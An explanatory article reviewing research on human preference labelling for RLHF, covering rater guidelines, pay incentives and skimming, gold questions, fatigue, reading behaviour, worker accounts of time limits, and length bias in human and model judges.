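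For InstructGPT, OpenAI at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful. Raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer, so during the project OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant or contained violent content.

OpenAI also told the InstructGPT raters how to prioritise conflicting criteria, but the instructions differed by stage. Helpfulness to the user came first when they labelled training data, while truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluation. A rater following these instructions could therefore prefer a full answer to a dangerous request in the first stage and a refusal in the second.

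Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Buyl and colleagues quote the company's reasoning that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" might be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. This approach works when raters' mistakes cancel out, but it works less well if some raters reward caution and others reward compliance, because the pooled label then depends on how many of each the project recruited.

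Nvidia's guidelines for raters became more detailed over the course of its HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines defined each of these, gave criteria for every score and included worked examples. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, more than 6,400 raters compared answers and wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. They had to mark down answers in the wrong language and consider whether code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. They could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use language models.

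### Do tighter guidelines remove noise?

The weighted kappa of 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* shows little about how far its detailed guidelines raised agreement, because the Nvidia team calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair, the team kept only the three labels that agreed most with each other, and discarded the pair if those labels were still more than two points apart. Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of only 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, when they included all the labels. The two projects also asked raters different questions, so filtering may not be the only reason for the gap.

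*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides some more direct evidence. Its guidelines told raters to focus on the substance of an answer. When the researchers used a language model to classify the raters' written justifications, only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness. The researchers take this as a sign that the guidance worked, but it may only have affected what raters wrote, since a rater who knows that style should not count has a reason not to mention it. The 5.9% also excludes length, which some people might call style but the researchers counted separately. The study had no comparison group without the guidance.

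A better test would give the same pairs to two similar groups of raters, one with loose guidelines and one with detailed guidelines, and check the labels against known facts as well as against each other. None of these projects did that. *Safe RLHF* has the closest result, which is higher agreement when helpfulness and safety were labeled separately. Separate labels removed a conflict between the criteria but didn't tell raters how to resolve it.

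Agreement is also a poor measure of whether a rule has improved the labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer of two correct answers and 40% prefer the shorter. Two raters picked at random then agree 52% of the time. If the rule is to choose the shorter of two correct answers, and everyone obeys, they always agree. But no one was making a mistake before, and the labels now reflect the preference of whoever wrote the rule, even though 60% of raters prefer the other answer.

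Such rules can affect the trained model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that a reward model trained only on its code comparisons got 54.8% of the coding questions right on JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts. That is barely better than guessing, and a model trained only on the science comparisons got 66.7%. The paper suggests that its instructions about comments and style may be the reason. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, and the coding part of the test is small. The same labels might still suit a company that wants readable code.

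Rules also can't settle every case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares raters to judges, who have to decide what a general principle means in the case before them. A phrase like "avoid harm" does not contain instructions for borderline cases, and a longer guideline adds more phrases that someone has to interpret. Buyl and colleagues describe a trade-off. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs that no principle covers but creates more conflicts, while making the principles narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered.

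*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, found that even trained raters kept meeting pairs that were too ambiguous or too dependent on context to judge with confidence. Raters may also pick up unwritten rules. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from the translation company Translated more often reported a slight difference. The paper suggests that the firms may have trained their raters differently, but notes that Translated's raters may have had easier prompts.

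The case for a rule is strongest where there is a fact to check or the developer has already made a decision. Raters do not need freedom to decide whether parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, whether a French question should get a French answer, or whether the model should refuse a request that company policy already covers. The case is weaker for length, format and tone. A developer may have good reasons to want short answers, but if it instructs raters to choose the shorter answer, their choices do not show what they prefer.

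## Do tiredness and pay per task make raters careless?

Even with clear guidelines, a rater has to read both answers carefully before choosing, which takes time. Crowdwork platforms usually pay a piece rate, a fixed amount per completed task, so a rater who reads carefully earns less per hour than one who skims. Tiredness also encourages skimming, because careful reading takes more effort at the end of a long session.

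Experiments show that pay can change how carefully people do some online tasks, but few of these experiments used preference labels. Direct evidence on tired preference raters is even rarer.

### How a piece rate rewards skimming

In a hypothetical project that pays $0.30 per comparison, a rater who reads both answers and checks the facts needs three minutes per comparison, so she finishes 20 an hour and earns $6. A rater who skims needs 45 seconds, so she finishes 80 an hour and earns $24.

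The company could refuse to pay for bad labels. If it rejects a share q of the skimmer's labels and none of the careful rater's, the skimmer earns 24 × (1 − q) dollars an hour, which is less than $6 only if q is above 75%. In general, careful work pays better only if

q > 1 − (time to skim / time to read carefully)

Rejecting wrong labels can't achieve this on its own. Someone who tosses a coin picks the worse answer only half the time. A company that needs raters doesn't know every right answer, but even if it did and rejected every wrong label, a coin-tosser working at the skimmer's pace would earn $12 an hour, twice as much as the careful rater.

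A fixed payment rewards raters for rushing even when it is based on a fair hourly rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used times from a pilot study to set payments so that someone who took the median time would earn $15 an hour. One group on Prolific received $7.50, which implies a median of 30 minutes, so anyone who finished in 15 minutes would have earned $30 an hour.

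Paying raters for actual hours removes the gain from skimming, but they may then work slowly. OpenAI paid its summarisation raters by the hour and kept only those who worked fast enough, which brings back some of the pressure to hurry.

### Removal, reputation and time limits

Raters have more reason to be careful if careless work can get them removed from a project. Suppose the project removes the skimmer after an hour. He leaves with $24, which the careful rater needs four hours to earn. The threat of removal gives him little reason to slow down if the project would have ended by then anyway, or if he can start on another one the same afternoon.

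On MTurk, a rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, the share of submitted tasks that employers have accepted. The researchers behind the $15 rate admitted only MTurk workers with a rating of at least 99%. Someone with 200 submitted tasks falls below that after three rejections and loses access to such studies. Losing that access can outweigh the gain from skimming even when employers reject far fewer than 75% of skimmed labels.

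Time limits can encourage or discourage skimming. If the invented project pays nothing for comparisons that take more than two minutes, the careful rater loses her income while the skimmer keeps his. If raters instead have to wait three minutes before they can submit, everyone earns at most $6 an hour, so skimming no longer raises a rater's earnings. But a minimum time doesn't ensure that raters read, since they can spend the three minutes in another browser tab.

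### What gold questions can catch

Gold questions are tasks with known answers, which a company mixes in with the rest to find careless raters. How well they work depends on the kind of carelessness. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe two ways to add effort to a model of preference labels:

- The rater pays full attention to a share θ of the pairs and guesses on the rest.
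- The rater pays partial attention to every pair, which shrinks the difference between the two answers' scores. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(r₁ − r₂)), where θ is 1 for full attention and 0 for guessing.

The table applies both versions to imaginary raters. On a close pair, the better answer leads by one point, and on a clear pair it leads by five. The gold questions are all clear pairs, and raters pass if they get at least eight out of ten right.

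| Rater | Picks the better answer, close pair | Picks the better answer, clear pair | Passes the gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 73% | 99% | over 99% |
| Half attention on every pair | 62% | 92% | 96% |
| Guesses on half the pairs | 62% | 75% | 52% |
| Guesses on every pair | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The two half-careless raters do about equally badly on close pairs, but the gold questions usually miss the one who pays half attention throughout. Harder gold questions would catch more of these raters, but attentive raters with a different view would fail them too. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend gold questions with near-certain answers.

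They also recommend that gold questions look like the rest of the work, because raters who recognise them can save their attention for those. For these questions, they pick the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. But if the reward model and the earlier raters both favour the same superficial cue, a rater who uses that cue instead of reading will pass.

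With only two gold questions, a rater who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens, or up to a hundred.

### Does higher pay improve quality?

The best-known experiments on pay, which did not involve preference labels, are two that Mason and Watts ran on MTurk in 2009. They found that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. They attributed this to anchoring, in which people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than those who were paid less. However, paying by quota, for a set amount of work, produced better work at lower cost than a comparable piece rate.

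Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result when they had 1,000 MTurk workers proofread an article with 20 inserted typos. The task paid everyone $0.50. After accepting it, some workers were told they would get an extra $1 if they found 75% of the typos that others found, and some were told they would get the extra $1 regardless. Both groups found 1.3 more typos on average than workers who were offered no extra money. The conditional bonus cost less because not everyone earned it. The researchers paid about $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

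The researchers also told half of the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the basic payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos. The others probably worked harder because they feared their work would be rejected, even though nobody had told them what would lead to a rejection.

Ho and colleagues use this fear of rejection to explain why their result differs from Mason and Watts's. They suggest that workers who don't know how good their work has to be will take more care when a rejection would cost them more. In earlier studies, the tasks were often easy or the instructions may have shown workers what was good enough, so higher pay gave them no reason to take more care. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing studies that used different tasks.

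In further proofreading experiments, the size of the bonus mattered more than the target. Workers improved by about the same amount whether the bonus required finding 25% or 75% of the typos that others found, though the result for 25% was statistically weaker. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. A bonus of five cents made little or no difference, while workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus.

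### When does extra effort help?

Ho and colleagues tested bonuses on four tasks and compared the results with how closely quality followed the time that workers spent.

| Task | Does more time go with better work? | Effect of a $1 bonus for good work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images are identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers than with any fixed payment |
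| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | No clear effect overall |
| Transcribing accented speech | No clear link | No clear effect |

They conclude that bonuses help when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. In the handwriting task, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. In the speech task they got only 75.4% right, but trying harder probably doesn't help someone who can't make out an accent. The study covered only four tasks, and the researchers note that the link between time and quality is a correlation.

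Extra effort probably improves some preference labels but not others. A rater who looks up when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra will notice if an answer gives the wrong year. More effort may not help a rater decide whether a short answer is better than a long one when both are correct. A bonus could therefore reduce factual mistakes while leaving most disagreements about style in place.

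Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot with fixed pay to find out whether a bonus is worth trying, and checking whether people who take longer do better work. This is harder with preference labels because the company needs pairs with known answers to measure quality, and raters may spend longest on the most difficult pairs and still get them wrong.

### An experiment with preference raters

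Liu and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 people from Prolific, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. Anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the basic payment, as the task description had said.

For 45 people, the two gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added instruction, such as to select Response 2 to get the bonus. The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs by comparing each person's choices with the dataset's existing labels, using only pairs on which a reward model strongly agreed with those labels.

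| Type of gold question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated accurate raters from less accurate ones somewhat better. But each person judged only seven other pairs, so the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps is about a third of a pair per person. With 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

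The instructions may also have confused some careful raters. Raters were supposed to choose the safer answer, but one gold question included an instruction to choose Response 2, which explained how to use social media to hurt a former partner. Someone who chose Response 1 may have read everything and thought the instruction was part of the user's prompt.

Liu and colleagues suggest that disguised gold questions influence how carefully people work, but their experiment can't show this because everyone could earn the bonus, so there was no comparison group without it. At most, the results show that disguised questions are better at identifying careful raters, which can help a company decide whom to keep.

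### Pass marks and proportional bonuses

Liu and colleagues also analysed bonuses mathematically, using a standard economic model in which a company sets the pay and a rater then chooses how hard to work. If raters' effort were fixed at a level comfortably above the pass mark, their chance of failing would drop exponentially as the number of gold questions grew. But a rater who knows the test is accurate can ease off until only just above the pass mark, so the chance of failing falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Raising n from 25 to 100 then cuts the chance of failing by a little under 60%.

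*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares a pass mark with a bonus proportional to a rater's results. It measures the company's loss, which is how much worse off the company is than if it could observe effort directly. With n checked labels, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass mark and 1/n under a proportional bonus. Going from 25 to 100 checked labels therefore reduces the loss by 75% under a proportional bonus. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in a pass mark, because it gives the company firmer control over how much effort raters choose to make.

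These results assume that raters understand the bonus rule and work out how much effort is worthwhile. They also assume that each check shows something about effort, which it doesn't when a rater copies the answer from elsewhere. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that accuracy bonuses can become prohibitively expensive when raters can rely on near-perfect AI suggestions.

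### Does fatigue make labels worse?

Fatigue could affect labels in several ways. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe two habits known from surveys. Satisficing is giving a quick and easy response instead of thinking the question through, and straightlining is choosing the same option every time.

The harm from straightlining depends on the layout. If the software randomly decides which answer appears on the left, a rater who always clicks left produces random labels. If a newer model's answers always appear on the left, the same habit favours the newer model. Satisficing is harder to guard against, because a rater in a hurry may fall back on a superficial cue that other hurried raters also use, which gives their labels the same systematic bias.

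When Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2023, they knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They relied instead on survey research, including work by Jeong and colleagues, which found that how people responded changed severely in later stages. They also cite Hart and colleagues, who examined how tired people bias their answers to make the rest of a survey less burdensome.

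These findings may not carry over fully to preference labels. In a survey, answering "no" can save a person several follow-up questions, but choosing answer 1 over answer 2 usually saves no work, because the next pair comes either way. Raters do have an incentive to favor certain choices if those choices require less work. For example, if raters have to justify every choice except a tie, tired raters may start to choose ties more often.

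Practice also counteracts the effect of fatigue on labels. Raters learn the guidelines and the common faults in the answers, so labels could improve during the first hour and get worse later. A simple comparison of early and late labels would then show little change, even if both effects were strong.

The order of the pairs determines which topics get the most errors. Suppose a rater is right on 85% of pairs in the first hour and loses five percentage points every hour after that. By the fifth hour she is right on 65%, and her average over the session is 75%. If the software shuffles the pairs, labels on every topic are about 75% accurate. If all the coding questions come in the fifth hour, their labels are only 65% accurate, and the reward model learns less about good code than about other topics.

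Earlier pairs may also affect a rater's label. A mediocre answer can look good after several very poor ones. This effect should be stronger when raters score one answer at a time, since in a comparison it can make both answers look better without changing which one the rater prefers. Earlier pairs could still change a label if they draw attention to a particular quality, such as brevity.

A project could test for these effects by giving the same pairs to different raters at different points in a session, repeating some pairs and including some with known answers. The OpenAI summarisation team's check for drift could detect a slow change over the project, but not fatigue that built up during each working day and was gone by the next morning.

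### What raters read before choosing

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) looked directly at effort by recording how people read the answers they compared. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They recruited 300 people on Prolific and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so each pair had three raters. All the text was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over it to read, which let the researchers estimate how long each person looked at each word.

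On average, participants covered 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompt. They may have read more than that, because a word counted as covered only if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and people pass over short words such as "a" and "the" faster than that even when they read normally.

Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected answers and 15.6 in chosen ones. The researchers suspect that people often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it. Some people may also have stopped early for other reasons and missed something that would have changed their minds.

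Participants re-read a section in 54% of the comparisons. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected answer in 25.4% and to the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on their chosen answer, which suggests that they were checking it before they submitted. They seem to have put less effort into checking whether they had judged the rejected answer unfairly.

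### Did less reading lead to more disagreement?

Participants in PreferRead often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% agreement if raters choose each side equally often. But those who disagreed had read 57% of the words, compared with 58% for those who agreed, and the difference was not statistically significant. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality.

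Agreement is a weak test of quality, however, because two people who skim may both fall for the same confident opening.

Differences between pairs could also hide harm from skimming. When one answer is obviously bad, people need to read less and are also more likely to agree. That would make skimming look harmless even if it caused mistakes on harder pairs. A fairer test would compare people who read more of a pair with those who read less of it, and check their choices against a known correct choice.

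Other reading habits did correlate with agreement, including re-reading, which was more common among people who agreed. Those who disagreed moved back and forth between the two answers more and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Both could be signs of a difficult choice.

The researchers suggest that projects could flag unusually fast reading as a sign of a poor label, but their results give little support for this, because people who agreed had read slightly faster. Such a rule could still catch people who hardly read at all. The study can't show how well it would do so, because the researchers removed the 1.9% of comparisons in which participants had read less than a tenth of the words.

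Conditions in the study also differed from those in paid labelling. Participants had to uncover the text with the mouse, which some pilot participants said slowed them down. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the texts. Ten pairs are also too few to show what happens after several hours. PreferRead is good evidence that raters often choose without finishing both answers, but it doesn't show that this is harmless.

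### Workers' accounts of time limits

Workers who train language models for a living describe pressures that these experiments did not reproduce. Their accounts are personal testimony, and workers with complaints may be more willing than satisfied ones to talk to a union or a journalist.

For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union group and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and carried out 15 interviews. More than half of the workers who were given estimated times for their tasks felt that these were often too short to do the work accurately. But 87% of respondents also said that they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, so poor work may come from a lack of training as well as a lack of time.

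AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier, which Scale AI owns, and for Outlier's competitors. Most of them wrote prompts or evaluated answers. Outlier workers described an on-screen timer. When the time ran out, they could abandon the task or continue at a lower rate. Two workers on different continents said they got nothing if they also used up the overtime. Not all projects had this rule.

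One teacher told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document and fixing one of the two problems the system had flagged. Time ran out before the teacher could fix the other, and there was no prospect of payment. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions about the alleged unpaid work.

A contractor whom the news site bianet calls Victoria gave a similar account of her work for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project also tripled its workforce, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. When work is this scarce, a worker who spends longer on one task may also miss the next.

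If these accounts are accurate, careful work on some projects is riskier than the piece-rate calculation implies, because a rater who needs a little more time can lose the payment for the whole task, not just earn less per hour. But many of the tasks workers described were longer than a simple comparison of two answers, and the workers mostly talked about lost income and stress. The union report links poor working conditions to riskier AI systems, but a survey of how workers feel about their deadlines can't measure how many labels they got wrong.

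## Do raters prefer longer answers?

A rater can see which of two answers is longer without reading either in full. In most public preference datasets, raters choose the longer answer somewhat more often than the shorter one. This doesn't prove length bias, a preference for the longer answer beyond what its content justifies, because the extra text may be useful.

### How often the longer answer wins

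*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checked how often the rule "the longer answer is better" matches the labels in three datasets. The rule matched 55.7% of labels in WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions, 59.6% in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of chatbot conversations.

Only the WebGPT figure comes from raters. The Stack Exchange labels come from upvotes, which also depend on how many people saw each answer. Nobody compared the answers in RLCD. A language model wrote both answers in each pair under different instructions, one of which might ask for unhelpful output, and the dataset labels the answer written under that instruction as worse.

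Two other human-labeled datasets show a similar pattern. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs, according to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) compared the answers that people had ranked first and second in 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant. The top answer was longer in 1,894 pairs, shorter in 1,083, and within ten words of the other in 223.

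| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% |
| Anthropic | People | 58% |
| OpenAssistant sample | People | 59%, or 64% without the near-ties |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Instructions given to the model | 63.1% |

These effects are modest. Raters would produce the WebGPT figure of 55.7% if they automatically chose the longer answer on 11.4% of pairs and chose the longer and shorter answers equally often on the rest. They would also produce it if they judged every pair carefully and the longer answer was better 55.7% of the time.

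Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared 14 widely used datasets and found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones. They describe this as length bias in human labelling, but not all of the datasets contain purely human judgements. A reward model supplied the labels in one, and the developers of another had replaced the preferred answers with text from GPT-4.

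### When the longer answer is better

Singhal and colleagues give an example in which the longer answer is clearly better. The question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The short answer is paper cups and plastic cups, which is wrong. The much longer one correctly gives iron nails and aluminium nails, then discusses the other options. A rater may prefer the longer answer because it is correct, not because it is longer.

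Prompts often do not show how much the user wants to read. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. In such cases, preferring the longer answer is partly a matter of taste.

Raters also don't prefer longer answers to every kind of question. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, it tended to give longer answers lower scores (the correlation between length and score was about −0.3). They suggest that a short answer, such as a refusal, is often the harmless one.

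A verbosity score does not show whether an answer's length is justified. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines, raters score verbosity relative to what the prompt asked for, and an answer can get the top score either because it repeats itself or because it contains "rich and insightful detail".

A long answer could also win because raters miss its mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged whether chatbot answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. Seven answers had a wrong conclusion. The professionals had an estimated 25% chance of catching the error in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

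This is weak evidence that length hides errors, since participants did worst on the short answers. The seven wrong answers were divided among three lengths, so each estimate rests on only two or three answers, and the difficulty of particular questions could explain the pattern. Even the "long" answers had no more than 150 words.

### Comparing answers of similar length

One way to separate length from quality is to compare only answers of about the same length. Hu and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers from GPT-4. The usual reference answers average 364 words. They had GPT-4 write five more sets, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words, and compared each test answer with a reference answer in the same range.

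AlpacaEval normally uses a language model as the judge, but Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 technology professionals and researchers who knew language models well as judges. When GPT-4 was told to answer in detail, these people preferred its answers to the usual references 61.6% of the time. Against references of similar length, they preferred its answers 56.0% of the time, so about half of its lead over an even split disappeared.

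GPT-4's concise answers also did better when compared with references of similar length. People preferred them 29.6% of the time, up from only 10.8% against the usual references.

Not all of these changes reflect bias, because a longer reference answer usually contains more information, and matching for length removes some real differences in content. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that cutting or expanding an answer to fit a range can change its quality. Two answers in the same range can still differ by almost 200 words.

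A simpler method, which uses existing comparisons, is to calculate a model's win rate separately for pairs where its answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, then average the two. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this made results less sensitive to length. But the method becomes unreliable when one model almost always writes more, because one group then contains very few pairs.

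### Adding length to the Bradley-Terry model

Regression can use all the pairs, whatever their lengths. Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The organisation behind it, LMSYS, ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms for style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

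Here β is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, lists, headings or bold text). Each γ measures how strongly votes follow that feature when the other features stay the same.

For length, z is based on (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), where L_A and L_B are the two answers' lengths in tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalises the features so that their coefficients are comparable.

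| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against an equally strong model, assuming that one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual with normalised features. The coefficient for lists drops by almost three-quarters once the regression includes length, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

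Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini down from 6th to 15th and Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 14th.

The β terms account for models that are both better and wordier in general, but not for a single answer that is longer because it includes a necessary explanation. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational for this reason, since step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and more accurate. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) adds emoji and emotional tone to the regression and gives the same warning.

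The coefficients also describe volunteers, who choose their own prompts and aren't paid per task. Paid raters could rely on length more or less than volunteers do.

### A worked example of length control

Dubois and colleagues used a similar regression to correct AlpacaEval for length, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. For a model m and a reference model b, their formula is

P(m beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d))

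The θ terms measure general quality, d measures the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ terms measure how much difficulty affects each model. In the length term, L is the length of an answer and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off for large differences, so the first 100 extra words count for more than another 100 when an answer is already 1,000 words longer.

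The coefficient φ measures how strongly length predicts the judge's choices. The researchers fit it separately for each model, so AlpacaEval has no single length coefficient to compare with Chatbot Arena's 0.249. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

For example, they told a version of GPT-4 to answer "with as much detail as possible" and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The detailed answers won 64.3% of the time before the correction and 51.6% after it.

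The length effect is easier to see in log-odds, the part of the formula inside the exponent. A win rate of 64.3% is ln(0.643 / 0.357), or 0.588 in log-odds, and 51.6% is 0.064. Ignoring differences between prompts, the length term contributed the difference of 0.524, almost nine-tenths of the advantage.

When the same model was told to be concise, the correction also raised its win rate, from 22.9% to 41.9%. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, which may mean they left out something useful.

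### Does the correction bring results closer to human judgement?

Correcting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favoured length more than the Arena's volunteers did. However, the comparison covered only 38 models, and the evidence that the correlation improved was borderline (p = 0.07).

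Correcting for length by regression can also inflate the scores of bad answers. To test this, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well and were about as long as the reference. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ reduced this to 12.2%.

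Hu and colleagues object that length-controlled win rates differ greatly from human judgements. For GPT-4's concise answers, the length-controlled rate was 35.2%, while people preferred those answers only 10.8% of the time. But the 10.8% comes from comparisons with much longer references, whereas the corrected rate estimates what would happen at equal length. The fairer comparison is with the human results for similar lengths:

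| Instruction to GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate, LLM judge | Human preference, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The correction comes fairly close for the first two instructions but is 9.5 points too low for the third, so it may also remove some of the quality people see in longer answers.

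### Adding words without adding content

A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without adding anything useful and see whether judges prefer it more often. Most such experiments use language models as judges, and few use people.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges on 50 pairs, each with an original answer and a padded version that contained no new facts. Three of the judges leaned towards the padded version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44 (positive scores mean a preference for padding). But they could also recognise content, choosing a complete answer over the same answer cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases.

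In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested both people and models. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o make the answers wordier, while trying to keep everything else the same. They made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

The models preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People were therefore slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated versions overall, although this average does not show how they responded to length alone.

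The rewriting also changed the content and style of the answers. One original answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol in one cumbersome sentence. A rater might like the added facts or dislike the style, and neither reaction would be to length alone.

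*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) compared how people and models judge pairs of speech clips, one concise and the other with richer wording but the same meaning. The five model judges preferred the richer clip 70.7% of the time on average. Human listeners preferred it 54.7% of the time, which was not clearly different from an even split.

Duration alone does not explain the judges' choices. They still preferred the richer clip about 70% of the time when both clips had the same duration, and padding or repeating the concise clip did not make it win.

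These two experiments give little evidence that people like padding. But the text experiment covered only 100 questions, and people may react differently to speech. Neither result rules out length bias in tired raters, who might use length as a shortcut.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues propose that length affects preferences mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide the quality Q of an answer into two parts:

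Q ∝ D + H

D is *desirability*, the probability that a judge would accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxic language, but not on length. H is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer, which the researchers measure as its conditional entropy given the prompt.

They tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 as the judge. In one test, they kept information mass roughly constant and asked for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic. These lost to ordinary answers by a wide margin. Answers pasted three times also lost more often than they won, because repetition adds no information and makes the text less coherent.

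Then they asked for concise or detailed answers without asking for any change in desirability. The detailed answers had the highest information mass and won most often, followed by the ordinary answers and then the concise ones.

The reference answers they wrote for different word ranges show where this pattern stops. GPT-4 compared each set with ordinary GPT-4 answers, which averaged 364 words.

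| Word range | Average length | Information mass (average entropy per answer) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 146 words | 0.51 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 words | 0.58 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 words | 0.60 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 words | 0.62 | 71.2% |
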